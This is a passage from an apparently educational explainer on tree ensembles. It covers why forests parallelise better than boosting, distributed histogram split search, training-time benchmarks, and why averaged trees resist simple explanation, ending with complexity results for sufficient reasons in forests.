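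Memory can be a tighter limit. In *RobustModelMaker* (2026), a program that fits many models to bootstrap samples, every parallel worker holds its own copy of the training data, so fifty workers using a 10-gigabyte data set fill 500 gigabytes. Software can avoid most of this copying. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, processes share a single copy of any data larger than one megabyte, according to the section of its guide titled *Parallelism, resource management, and configuration*. *Vectorized Dynamic Histograms for Sparse Oblique Forests* (Lubonja, Wan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Google's library YDF never copies the data and instead represents the cases at each point in a tree by a list of row numbers. But every unfinished tree needs some working space, so peak memory grows with the number of trees in progress, as *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature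 Selection* (2026) points out. If memory allows only 20 trees at a time, the 500 trees take 25 minutes however many processors are free.

### Why boosting has to wait

Each boosted tree is fitted to the residuals left by the one before it, so extra processors don't speed up boosting if each tree has to be grown on a single processor. If each tree takes one minute, 500 boosted trees take 500 minutes on 50 processors, the same as on one. A second processor could start the next tree early only by using the old residuals, and that tree would then repeat the first tree's correction instead of adding to it.

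Theorists have asked whether a better algorithm could finish boosting in fewer sequential rounds. They assume a base learner, such as a program that grows small trees, whose error rate is at least γ lower than that of guessing, however the cases are weighted. AdaBoost then needs on the order of 1/γ² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. For trees that are right 55% of the time, γ is 0.05 and 1/γ² is 400. *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting* (2023) proves that reducing the rounds below the order of 1/γ, or 20 in this example, requires exponentially more calls to the base learner. Lyu, Wu and Yang (2024) later proved in *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* that using even slightly fewer rounds than AdaBoost requires exponentially more work in training.

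da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen (2024), in *Optimal Parallelization of Boosting*, then worked out the exchange rate almost exactly. Dividing the number of rounds by *R* takes about *e*<sup>*dR*</sup> trees per round, apart from constants in the exponent and smaller factors, where *d* measures how flexible the base learner is. If those constants were 1 and *d* were 5, halving the rounds would take about 22,000 trees per round, and quartering them about 485 million.

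The algorithm that achieves this rate uses bagging inside boosting, an idea from Lyu and colleagues. It draws many samples according to the current case weights and grows a tree on each in parallel. It then takes several boosting steps in a row, each time choosing a tree from this pool that still does well enough under the updated weights. The pool has to be enormous because the weights soon differ greatly from those used to grow the trees.

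These are worst-case results, and Lyu and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which similar hybrids worked well. The proofs also treat the base learner as a black box, so they don't rule out growing each tree faster, as the popular boosting programs do.

### One split search, step by step

LightGBM's bins also make the search for splits easier to share among machines, because they can exchange totals for each bin instead of individual cases. Suppose a boosted model with squared-error loss is trained on 1,000 borrowers, with 500 on machine A and 500 on machine B. The machines find the top split of the next tree as follows.

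1. Before the first tree, the program divides each feature's values into bins. Age has four bins here, but 256 is typical, according to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*.
2. Each machine calculates the current residuals of its own borrowers.
3. Each machine goes through its borrowers and adds up, for every bin of every feature, the number of borrowers and the sum of their residuals. These totals are the histograms.
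4. The machines add their histograms together.
5. For each feature, the program tries a cut between every two neighbouring bins.
6. It keeps the best cut found on any feature, and each machine sends its own borrowers left or right.

To compare cuts, the program can use XGBoost's gain formula without the penalties. For squared error, a group's score is the square of the sum of its residuals, divided by its number of borrowers. A cut reduces the sum of squared errors by the combined score of the two new groups minus the score of the whole group. The whole group's score is 0 here because its residuals add up to 0. The table shows the histograms for age, with the number of borrowers followed by the sum of their residuals.

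| Age | Machine A | Machine B | Together | Error reduction from a cut above this bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 100, +30 | 100, +20 | 200, +50 | 15.6 |
| 30–39 | 150, +20 | 100, +20 | 250, +40 | 32.7 |
| 40–49 | 150, −20 | 150, −20 | 300, −40 | 13.3 |
| 50 or over | 100, −20 | 150, −30 | 250, −50 | no cut |

The best cut on age is at 40. It puts 450 borrowers with a residual sum of 90 on one side and 550 with a sum of −90 on the other, so the reduction is 8,100/450 + 8,100/550 = 32.7. One machine with all the data would have found the same totals, so splitting the work does not change the tree, apart from possible rounding differences. The machines exchanged eight numbers each for age, and that count does not depend on how many borrowers they hold.

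The next splits need histograms for both new groups, but the program has to count only one of them. Suppose the lowest income bin holds 300 borrowers with a residual sum of 60, and 180 of them, with a sum of 50, are in the younger group. The older group must then have 120 borrowers in that bin, with a sum of 10. LightGBM counts the smaller group and finds the other by subtraction, according to *Features* in its documentation.

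Histograms save time even on one processor. A program without them usually sorts the cases by every feature at each split, which takes time proportional to *n* log *n*, while filling a histogram takes time proportional to *n*. With 256 bins, the program also has at most 255 cuts to try, however many cases there are.

### How far a single tree can be shared out

The machines can divide the features instead of the cases. In LightGBM's version, every machine holds all the data, searches only its own features and compares its best split with the others'. This takes little communication, but every machine still has to send all the cases left or right, so dividing the cases works better for large data sets. Within a single computer, scikit-learn's threads divide the work by feature when they build histograms and search for splits, and by case when they compute residuals and send cases left or right.

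As processors are added, the work they cannot share soon takes up most of the training time. Suppose a tree takes one minute on one processor, and 50 processors do 95% of that work 50 times as fast, while the other 5% takes as long as before. Each tree then takes 0.05 + 0.95/50 = 0.069 minutes, so 500 boosted trees take about 35 minutes, compared with 10 for the forest. Even with unlimited processors, the boosted trees would take 25 minutes.

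Moving data through memory also limits training speed. Song (2026), in *EMA-FS*, timed LightGBM on 80,000 cases with 500 features, using four threads. Building histograms took 69% of the time and finding the best cuts took 26%. Song tried eight ways to speed up the histogram code, but none had a measurable effect because the processors were already waiting for data from memory. Adding processors that share the same memory therefore probably helps less than the arithmetic above suggests.

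Graphics processors, which perform thousands of simple calculations at once, are well suited to building histograms, but only when there are enough histograms to build. They gave little speed-up in *Efficient K-generalizable Learned Search* (2026), where LightGBM had only about 11 features. LightGBM also splits one leaf at a time, always the one whose split reduces the loss most, so even the splits within a tree must be made in sequence.

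Graphics processors can speed up training considerably on very large data sets. In 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA reported that XGBoost 3.0 trained on one terabyte of data up to eight times as fast on a single GH200 as on a machine with 112 conventional cores. The GH200 combines a graphics processor with a conventional one. This is the best case reported by the company that sells the chip. The data did not fit in the graphics processor's 80 gigabytes of memory, so the program streamed them in again for every boosting round.

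Whole boosted models can also train in parallel. The first five models in the five-fold cross-validation that Ridgeway recommends do not depend on one another, and neither do models with different learning rates.

### Measured training times

Lubonja and colleagues timed several programs on one cloud machine with 48 cores. Their standard settings were 240 fully grown trees for a forest and 300 trees of depth six for a boosted model. Two of the data sets come from particle physics: HIGGS, with 10.5 million cases and 28 features, and SUSY, with 4.5 million cases and 18 features. Epsilon has 400,000 cases and 2,000 features. Times are in seconds.

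| Model and program | HIGGS | SUSY | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest, YDF | 292 | 104 | 52 |
| Forest, LightGBM | 2,599 | 2,281 | out of memory |
| Boosted trees, YDF | 747 | 268 | 490 |
| Boosted trees, XGBoost | 22 | 7 | 56 |
| Boosted trees, LightGBM | 18 | 6 | 53 |
| Boosted trees, CatBoost | 36 | 15 | 24 |

When training a forest, YDF grows a separate tree on each thread. LightGBM splits only the work within each tree across threads, even when the trees are independent. Lubonja and colleagues attribute LightGBM's slow forest training to this. Its forests took 9 times as long to train as YDF's on HIGGS and 22 times as long on SUSY.

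LightGBM's boosted trees trained 16 times faster than YDF's forest on HIGGS, although they had to be built one after another. They were only six levels deep, while the forest's trees grew until their leaves were pure, and LightGBM could reuse bins it had calculated at the start. On Epsilon, which has 2,000 features, the two took about the same time. The forest saved a lot of work there by testing only 45 features at each split, while the boosted model tested them all. Lubonja and colleagues warn that these are not like-for-like comparisons, and they could not explain why YDF's own boosted trees were so much slower than the other programs'.

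Boosting also did better in scikit-learn's *Comparing Random Forests and Histogram Gradient Boosting models*, where it was more accurate than the forest for the same training time. That comparison used two cores and a much smaller data set, with 20,640 cases and eight features. The guide makes an exception for problems with many classes, because boosting then grows a separate tree for every class in each round. For the 26 printed letters, 500 rounds would take 13,000 trees. However, the 26 trees in a round all start from the same predictions, so a program could grow them in parallel.

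### Cheaper splits

A forest can also train faster than boosting without parallel computation. In 2001 Breiman trained both on 7,291 handwritten zip-code digits with 256 features, using a 250 MHz Macintosh. A forest of 100 trees took 4.0 minutes, while AdaBoost took almost three hours. The forest was faster because it tested one random feature at each split, whereas AdaBoost's trees tested all 256.

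The forest trained in four minutes, which used one feature per split, misclassified 7.8% of the test digits, compared with 6.2% for AdaBoost. A forest that tested several features per split misclassified 6.3%, but each split took more computation.

Boosting can test fewer features too, though this doesn't always save time. Song limited each LightGBM tree to a random 30% of the features. On the artificial data with 500 features, training was 2.8 times as fast and the AUC fell from 0.960 to 0.953. On records of card transactions with 432 features, training slowed from 4.9 to 5.7 seconds, because LightGBM's feature sampling took more time than it saved.

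### Prediction is parallel for both

Once training ends, the trees of a boosted model can be evaluated independently, like those of a forest. Each tree's contribution for a new case depends only on the leaf the case falls into, and the contributions can be added in any order. In the earlier example with four cases, the starting value and first three trees contribute 4, −1.25, −0.625 and −0.5625 to the prediction for *x* = 1. One processor could add the first two to get 2.75, another could add the last two to get −1.1875, and the total would still be about 1.56. When there are many new cases, it is simpler to give each processor all of the trees and some of the cases, as scikit-learn does.

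### What one tree passes to the next

The trees in a forest exchange no information during training, so nothing makes them split the data in the same way. If 300 of them split on income, they may use different cut points and split at different levels, and any similarity comes from the data they share.

Each new boosted tree depends on the earlier ones only through the running total of their predictions, not through which features they used or where they split. Replacing the first tree in the four-case example with two copies, each with half the original leaf values, would leave the running total and every later tree unchanged. Boosting improves the trees' combined predictions, but it does not arrange their branches into a common structure that a person could read.

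## Why no single branch explains an ensemble's prediction

Suppose a lender averages three trees to estimate the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. Each tree has one question for every applicant and a second for those who answer yes. Income and debt are in thousands of dollars.

| Tree | First question | If no | Second question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income above 35? | 0.4 | Debt below 15? | 0.5 | 0.8 |
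| 2 | Age below 35? | 0.7 | Income 45 or less? | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | Debt above 8? | 0.8 | Age above 28? | 0.2 | 0.7 |

An applicant aged 30 has an income of 40 and a debt of 10. All six answers are yes, so the trees predict 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, and the average is 0.6. The lender approves anyone with an average of at least 0.5, so this applicant gets the loan.

With a single tree, the lender could explain the approval by reading out one branch. Here the prediction of 0.6 is an average over three branches, none of which ends in 0.6 or guarantees approval. If the applicant were 27, the branch in tree 1 would still apply, because it does not involve age, but tree 3 would predict 0.2 and the average would drop to 0.43. If a 27-year-old was refused and then heard that someone else was approved for having "income above 35 and debt below 15", they could fairly object that they met both conditions.

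The last column of this table gives the lowest and highest averages among all applicants who meet a branch's conditions.

| Branch | Its own prediction | Possible averages |
|---|---|---|
| Income above 35, debt below 15 | 0.8 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| Age below 35, income 45 or less | 0.3 | 0.30 to 0.63 |
| Debt above 8, age above 28 | 0.7 | 0.47 to 0.73 |

The conditions on one branch are always enough to determine a single tree's prediction, but none of the applicant's three branches is enough on its own to determine even this ensemble's decision.

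In 1996 Breiman wrote that bagged trees gain accuracy but lose "a simple and interpretable structure". By 2001 he was calling the workings of a 100-tree vote a "tangled web" and the job of following them a "Herculean task". The loan trees are far smaller than real ones. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) notes that forests typically consist of many deep trees, which makes the paths behind even one prediction hard to follow. If 500 trees are each 30 levels deep, a single prediction can depend on up to 15,000 conditions.

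### Why the branches cannot simply be combined

The applicant's income of 40 counts in their favour in tree 1, which splits at 35, and against them in tree 2, which splits at 45. The effects differ because tree 1 compares the applicant with people who earn 35 or less, while tree 2 compares them with young people who earn more than 45. If debt and age stay the same, the ensemble's average is 0.47 for incomes up to 35, 0.60 for incomes between 35 and 45, and 0.70 above that. The ensemble therefore gives an income of 40 a better score than 30 and a worse one than 50, but neither branch alone shows that higher incomes score better throughout.

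The same thing happens with the other two features. Being 30 counts against the applicant in tree 2 and for them in tree 3. A debt of 10 helps in tree 1 and hurts slightly in tree 3.

The trees also start with different splits, and each later split applies only to the group selected by the earlier ones. In tree 1, a debt below 15 raises the prediction from 0.5 to 0.8, but only for people who earn more than 35. Tree 1 does not split people who earn less by debt. Tree 3 splits everyone by debt at 8, then splits by age only the people whose debt is above 8. The trees' debt splits can't be added up into one statement about how much a low debt changes the prediction, because each measures the effect among different people.

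The leaf values come from different groups too. Suppose the applicant's leaf in tree 1 contains 100 past borrowers, 80 of whom repaid, and the applicant's leaf in tree 2 contains 100, 30 of whom repaid. If ten borrowers are in both leaves, the two rates would be 80% and 30% whether all ten repaid or none did. Each rate can therefore be accurate for its own group without showing how often people in both groups, like the applicant, repay. The ensemble combines these rates into a prediction for those people, which may not match the repayment rate in any group of actual borrowers. In a bagged ensemble, each tree also has its own bootstrap sample, so even two trees with the same split at an income of 35 would have slightly different leaf values.

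Correlated features also make an ensemble harder to interpret, because one can substitute for another. If the lender's data include savings, which tend to rise with income, some trees will split on savings where others split on income. A reader who counts only the splits on income will underestimate how much the applicant's overall financial position affects the prediction.

Random forests make such substitutions common. In *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation*, Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues (2026) simulated data with 100 features in which the outcome was the sum of four of them plus noise. Three other features had no effect on the outcome, but each had a correlation of 0.9 with the same one of those four. The forests drew ten features at random for each split, so that one useful feature was available at 10% of splits. At about 25% of splits, it was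 missing but at least one of its three stand-ins was available. Many branches can therefore contain a feature that has no effect on the outcome.

In a boosted model, a leaf value is a correction to the running total, so a branch can be misleading even about its own group. Suppose half of all borrowers repay, and the model starts from 0.5. The first tree adds 0.3 for people with an income above 35 and a debt below 15, which brings them to 0.8. Some of them are under 35 years old and earn 45 or less, and 55% of these younger borrowers repaid. If the second tree gives them a separate leaf, it subtracts 0.25 to bring them down to 0.55. On its own, that branch makes young people with moderate incomes look like bad risks, although they repay slightly more often than the average borrower. The second tree subtracts only because the first added too much for them. The two corrections nearly cancel,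 and if a third tree adds 0.05 for one of these borrowers, the final prediction is 0.6.

### Counting the combinations

Every case reaches exactly one leaf in each tree, so the ensemble's prediction depends on the combination of leaves. Three trees with three leaves each allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations. Some of these are impossible:

- Nobody earns both 35 or less (tree 1) and more than 45 (tree 2).
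- Nobody has a debt of both 15 or more (tree 1) and 8 or less (tree 3).
- Nobody is both 35 or over (tree 2) and 28 or under (tree 3).

Each of these conflicts rules out three combinations, one for each leaf of the remaining tree. No combination contains two of the conflicts, so nine are impossible and 18 can occur. Those 18 produce 11 different averages, while each tree alone can make only three predictions.

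Hara and Hayashi (2016), in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, write the same ensemble in two ways:

$$
F(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\sum_{i=1}^{L_t} z_{t,i}\,\mathbb{1}[x\in R_{t,i}]=\sum_{g=1}^{G} z_g\,\mathbb{1}[x\in R_g].
$$

Here *R*<sub>*t*,*i*</sub> is the set of cases that reach leaf *i* of tree *t*, *z*<sub>*t*,*i*</sub> is the value in that leaf, and α<sub>*t*</sub> is the weight of the tree, which is 1/3 for each loan tree. Each *R*<sub>*g*</sub> is a region, the set of cases that share one combination of leaves, and *z*<sub>*g*</sub> is the weighted sum of those leaves' values. For the loan ensemble, the middle expression has nine terms, one for each leaf, and the right-hand one has 18, one for each region. Nine leaves are easy to read, but each holds only part of a prediction. The regions give complete predictions, but there are more of them than leaves, and their number grows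 much faster.

The ensemble therefore has an if-then rule for the applicant. Anyone with an income above 35 and up to 45, a debt above 8 and below 15, and an age above 28 and below 35 gets 0.6. Such a rule needs at most one lower and one upper limit per feature, however many trees there are. But each additional tree can only leave those limits unchanged or move them closer together.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023) found in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* that, in random forests with fully grown trees, nearly every case in the data had a region to itself after just a handful of trees. A rule that covers only one known borrower is exact, but an applicant can learn little more from it than that people almost identical to them would get the same prediction.

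In general, if tree *t* has *L*<sub>*t*</sub> leaves, then *T* trees create at most

$$
L_1\times L_2\times\cdots\times L_T
$$

regions, or *L*<sup>*T*</sup> if every tree has *L* leaves. The number of trees is in the exponent, so it matters much more than their size. Three trees with 100 leaves each allow up to a million regions, while 100 trees with three leaves each allow about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup>. This fits a result in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* by Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), who proved that computers can find several kinds of explanation efficiently when an ensemble has only a few decision trees.

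A different limit comes from the thresholds. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, divide the space of possible cases into cells, using every threshold that appears anywhere in the ensemble. If feature *j* has *H*<sub>*j*</sub> different thresholds, the number of cells is

$$
(H_1+1)\times(H_2+1)\times\cdots\times(H_p+1),
$$

where *p* is the number of features. The prediction is the same everywhere inside a cell, so there can't be more regions than cells. The loan trees have two thresholds for each of three features, which happens to give 27 again.

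This limit is much lower when there are many trees and few features. A hundred trees with three leaves each have 200 splits. If these are spread evenly over three features, they create at most about 310,000 cells, but if they are spread over 20 features, with ten thresholds for each, they can create 11<sup>20</sup>, or about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada also counted the regions that actually exist in forests on small data sets. They added one tree at a time and checked which existing regions overlapped which new leaves. For the loan trees, this method gives 3 regions, then 8, then 18. In their forests, the number of regions was far below *L*<sup>*T*</sup>, but it still grew exponentially and passed a million after a few trees.

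An ensemble can have many regions and still behave simply. Hara and Hayashi trained XGBoost on 1,000 points in a square. Apart from a little noise, the outcome was 1 in two opposite quarters and 0 in the other two, so four regions were enough to describe the pattern, but the model used 744. The longer version of *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable* (2016) has an example in which only five trees create more than a thousand regions. When the true pattern is this simple and the model predicts well, many neighbouring regions must have almost the same prediction. The number of regions is still the number of rules someone would have to read to check the whole model without simplifying it.

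### Why accuracy and a dispersed explanation go together

The three trees' predictions for the applicant have a mean squared distance of 0.0467 from their average. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, the squared error of the average prediction is lower than the trees' average squared error by exactly this amount.

If someone picks one of the three trees at random and uses its prediction in place of the average, the expected squared gap between the two is also 0.0467. For a plain average, the improvement over a typical tree therefore equals the amount by which a typical tree misrepresents the ensemble. If all the trees were identical, any of them would fully explain the prediction, but averaging them would not improve it.

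In one extreme example, Breiman built a forest from a thousand individually weak features. Its average tree was wrong 60% of the time, but the forest as a whole was wrong 2.8% of the time. Most branches someone might pick to explain a correct prediction would therefore end in the wrong class.

Each branch also has very little influence in a large forest. Removing one of 500 trees that predict probabilities can change the average by at most about 0.002. If a lender deleted any one branch that the applicant follows, the prediction would barely change and the decision would almost always stay the same, so that branch can hardly explain either.

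Showing several trees instead of one narrows the gap. If *D* is the disagreement among *m* trees, the expected squared gap between the average of *k* randomly chosen trees and the average of all of them is

$$
\frac{D}{k}\cdot\frac{m-k}{m-1}.
$$

For two of the three loan trees this is 0.0117, a quarter of the gap for one tree. For ten trees out of 500 it is just under a tenth of *D*. Experiments by Kronziel and colleagues are consistent with this pattern. They used one to ten trees to represent forests of 500, and the predictions generally moved closer to the forest's as the number of trees grew. Carefully chosen trees often did better than random ones when there were only a few, but the advantage shrank as more were used. But ten trees are still a lot to read, and they have their own combinations of leaves.

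A single tree gives a clear explanation, but another sample might have changed it. Breiman's 2001 paper describes a similar problem in linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five of 30 features, and many of the resulting equations typically fit within 1% of the best one but differ in which features appear to matter. He suggested averaging over competing models as one way to make the result less arbitrary. In an example he cites, bagged logistic regressions, each using four of 15 measurements to predict whether chemicals were toxic, were more accurate and more stable than a single regression of that kind. Averaging makes the prediction depend less on the sample, but it does this by combining models whose explanations conflict.

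### Different predictions and different branches are not the same thing

Trees in an ensemble can differ in their predictions, in their structure, or in both. Only differences in their predictions make the average more accurate. Differences in structure are the main reason no single branch explains the ensemble's prediction.

Suppose three bagged trees each have a single split, at an income of 35. They predict 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 for people at or below it, and 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for people above it. Their average is also a tree with a single split at 35, and its leaves hold 0.4 and 0.7. Averaging has removed some variance, and the result is as easy to read as any of the three because the trees differ only in their leaf values. In practice, resampling and random draws of features change the splits too, so bagging and random forests usually lose the simple explanation that a single tree gives.

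Trees can also always make the same predictions but test features in a different order, as *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) describes. If a lender approves only people with an income above 35 and a debt below 15, one tree can test income first and another debt first. For someone with a low income and a high debt, the first tree's branch leads to refusal because of low income, and the second's because of high debt. Averaging the two trees doesn't improve the predictions, but their branches still give different explanations.

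To see how common this is, McTavish and colleagues took four data sets and listed all the small trees that fit each one almost as well as the best tree. They then counted the different sets of predictions those trees made. The table gives the average counts.

| Task | Trees | Trees that differ in their predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest within two years of leaving prison | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Acceptance of a coupon | 666 | 55 |
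| Wine quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Malignant breast tumours | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Each set of predictions came from about 5 to 12 trees on average. Many of the duplicates had only trivial redundancies, but even with those trees excluded, roughly 40% to 60% of the rest were duplicates. The differences between duplicates are harmless once noticed, and McTavish and colleagues remove them by rewriting each tree as a logical formula that does not depend on the order of the questions.

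A computer can also check quickly whether two trees are equivalent in this way. The method in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) compares each branch of one tree with each branch of the other. If two branches end in different predictions and a single case could follow both, the trees are not equivalent. If no such pair exists, the trees always agree. The loan applicant follows a branch to 0.8 in tree 1 and a branch to 0.3 in tree 2, so those two trees are not equivalent.

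Within one ensemble, the same prediction can come from different branches. The three loan trees give 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7 for a 50-year-old with an income of 30 and a debt of 20, and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for a 30-year-old with an income of 50 and a debt of 20. Both sets again average 0.6. The trees' predictions are much closer together for the 30-year-old than for the original applicant, with a mean squared distance from the average of 0.007 compared with 0.047. But the branches are no easier to combine, because they still start with different questions and use different cuts.

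In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that resembles a forest in structure also resembles it in its predictions. One of the 12 methods they compared picks the forest's most representative tree, the one with the smallest average distance from all the others. The distance depends on which features two trees split on, and splits near the top count for more. The three loan trees are equally far apart by this measure, so none is more representative than the others.

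In one simulation, eight of 100 features affected the outcome in a complicated way. Of all the methods, the most representative tree matched the forest's use of features most closely but its predictions least closely. The tree also explained little, because it contained 671 splits and used all 92 irrelevant features, so many of its branches included conditions unrelated to the outcome. When the effects were linear, a linear regression fitted to the forest's predictions reproduced them well, but its use of features had little in common with the forest's.

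The two kinds of similarity sometimes occur together. In a simulation of digit recognition with seven features, all of them useful, the most representative tree was best in both. On 67 benchmark data sets, the most representative tree matched the forest's use of features particularly well when there were few features and no strong correlations between numerical ones. These comparisons may understate how much the branches differ, because they cover only which features a model uses. Two trees that split on income at 35 and at 45 can count as identical.

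Each boosted tree after the first corrects errors left by the earlier trees rather than making its own estimate of the outcome, so the argument that links accuracy to disagreement does not carry over to boosting. In the boosted loan example, the first tree added 0.3, and the second improved the model by subtracting 0.25 to correct an error left by the first. Neither number estimates the chance of repayment, and the difference between them does not measure any gain in accuracy. These corrections also scatter the explanation across trees, because the second tree's branch makes sense only to someone who knows what the first tree had already added.

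Even a large ensemble can be explained if each tree has only one split. A thousand such trees, whether from bagging or boosting, can be regrouped into one curve for each feature. The loan trees can't be regrouped this way, because each tree's second question applies only to people who answered yes to its first.

Even so, the approval in the loan example has a short explanation. Anyone with an income above 35 and an age above 28 gets an average of at least 0.5, whatever their debt, so these two conditions are a sufficient reason for the decision. The income condition comes from tree 1 and the age condition from tree 3, and no branch contains both. Confirming that the two conditions are sufficient requires checking the nine combinations of leaves that such an applicant could reach. A forest with hundreds of trees has far too many combinations to check one by one.

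## How hard an ensemble is to explain, for people and for computers

A computer can search far more combinations of leaves than a person can read, so a forest that nobody could follow by hand might still have short explanations that software can find. Whether this helps depends on how long an explanation people can follow and how fast the search time grows with the number and size of the trees.

### What people can follow

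Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) write in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* that a person can easily work through a tree with only a few nodes. Several experiments have measured what happens as models get larger.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked people to solve problems using classifiers laid out as tables, trees and rules. People were slower, less accurate and less confident with larger models. They did best on all three measures with tables. A table and a tree can contain exactly the same rules, so layout matters as well as size.

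In *What Makes Classification Trees Comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues asked 69 people 98 questions about single trees that differed in depth, number of leaves and number of branches at each split. The most important factor was the depth of the deepest leaf they had to reach to answer the question. A large tree therefore poses little difficulty for someone who needs only one short branch of it.

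Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested how people use sets of if-then rules in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*. Participants predicted the model's output, checked a suggested output, or judged whether a change to the input would change the output. More complex rules mainly made people slower. Rules that defined new intermediate concepts slowed them most, while repeating the same condition in several rules had little effect. Judging the effect of a change was the hardest task.

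Understanding a model doesn't guarantee that people use it well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants. In most of the experiments, people predicted apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used two or eight features. Some participants saw the model's weights and others did not. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at working out what it would predict. But seeing the weights did not make people follow the model more when following it would have helped, and it made them worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

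None of these four experiments used a tree ensemble. Reading hundreds of trees must be harder than reading one, but the experiments do not measure how much harder. They are more useful for judging explanations that software extracts from an ensemble, since these are often short lists of conditions. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) cites studies in which such conditions helped people predict a model's behaviour better than feature importance scores did.

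### Reasons that are enough, and changes that flip a decision

While a sufficient reason is what was enough for a decision, a contrastive reason is a set of features that could change the prediction if their values changed and all the other features stayed the same. For the loan applicant in the three-tree example, age and income are each a contrastive reason on their own, but debt is not, because no change to debt alone would lead to a refusal.

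A sufficient reason must contain at least one feature from every contrastive reason. Otherwise, all the features of some contrastive reason could change, which could change the decision. The applicant's sufficient reason therefore has to include both age and income.

Shorter reasons are easier to read, but "shortest" can mean either that the reason has the fewest features possible or that no feature can be dropped without losing the guarantee. Suppose a model predicts "yes" if *A* is true, or if *B* and *C* are both true, and all three are true for some case. The smallest sufficient reason is *A* alone. *B* and *C* together are also sufficient, and this reason is irreducible because neither feature is enough without the other. A program can find an irreducible reason by starting with every feature and trying to remove each one in turn, keeping it only if the guarantee would fail without it.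 With 20 features, this takes 20 checks. Finding the smallest reason is harder because the program may have to compare many combinations of features.

### What voting does to the difficulty

Computer scientists measure a problem's difficulty by how running time grows with the problem's size. A method takes polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of that size. Trying every combination of yes-or-no features does not take polynomial time, because each extra feature doubles the number of combinations. Sixty features have about 10<sup>18</sup> combinations.

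Many questions have answers that are hard to find but easy to check. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. In coNP, every "no" has such a proof. The hardest problems in a class are called complete, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would lead to one for every problem in the class. Computer scientists generally assume that no such method exists for the complete problems of NP or coNP.

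Checking whether a set of features is a sufficient reason for a prediction is a coNP problem. One counterexample, a case with the same values for those features but a different prediction, proves that the set is not sufficient. There may be no short proof that it is sufficient, because the claim covers every possible case with those values.

Bassan and colleagues compared a single tree with an ensemble on this question and several others. The table gives the results, some of which come from earlier work.

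| Question about one prediction | Single tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Can changing at most *d* features flip the prediction? | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *d* features? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What share of the cases with these values get the same prediction? | Polynomial time | #P-complete |

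Σ₂ᵖ is a class of problems that involve deciding whether some choice works against every possible response. Here the choice is a set of features, and the responses are all the possible values of the other features. #P is a class of problems that involve counting solutions, which is usually harder than finding one. Computing exact Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, is also #P-hard for ensembles. These results apply both to majority votes, as in a random forest, and to the weighted votes of boosting.

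Checking a sufficient reason is simple for a single tree. The program fixes the chosen features, deletes every part of the tree that conflicts with them, and checks whether all the remaining leaves give the same prediction (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025, *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*). In an ensemble, the remaining leaves of a tree can disagree without changing the majority vote. The program therefore has to determine which leaves of different trees a single case can reach together, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of trees.

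### From a logical formula to a forest

A faster method that avoids going through the combinations is unlikely to exist. Bassan and colleagues show this by turning a problem already known to be hard into a forest. They start with a formula that is true if at least one of its terms is true, and a term is true if all its conditions hold. Deciding whether such a formula is true in every possible case is coNP-complete.

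The conversion has three steps.

1. For each of the *n* terms, build a tree that votes "yes" if all the conditions in the term hold, and "no" otherwise.
2. Add *n* − 1 trees that always vote "yes".
3. Let the 2*n* − 1 trees decide by majority, so that "yes" needs *n* votes.

The added trees are always one vote short of a majority. If any term is true, its tree supplies the missing vote; otherwise, the forest predicts "no". The forest therefore always gives the same answer as the formula.

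The formula "*A* and *B*, or not *A*, or not *B*" has three terms, so its forest has five trees, one for each term plus two added trees. If *A* is true and *B* is false, only the third term is true. Its tree and the two added trees vote "yes", which makes three votes out of five. At least one term is true for any values of *A* and *B*, so this forest always predicts "yes". Without the third term, the forest would have three trees, and the same case would get only one "yes" vote, so the prediction would be "no".

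For any case where the forest predicts "yes", the empty set is a sufficient reason only if the prediction stays "yes" when every feature is free to change, which means that the formula is always true. A program that could quickly check sufficient reasons for every forest could therefore quickly solve the original problem.

### Small trees are enough to make it hard

Each tree in this construction needs only one split for each condition in its term. The formula problem remains coNP-complete even when every term has at most three conditions, so limiting trees to three splits does not remove the difficulty. Ordyniak and colleagues prove hardness even for trees with at most two splits.

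The construction turns a problem about networks into a forest. Suppose a manager wants a team of three people who all get on. Ann, Ben and Cal get on with one another, but Dee gets on only with Cal. There are four yes-or-no features, one for each person, recording whether that person is on the team. The forest contains the following trees.

- For each of the two pairs that don't get on (Ann and Dee, Ben and Dee), four trees vote "no" if both people are on the team and "yes" otherwise.
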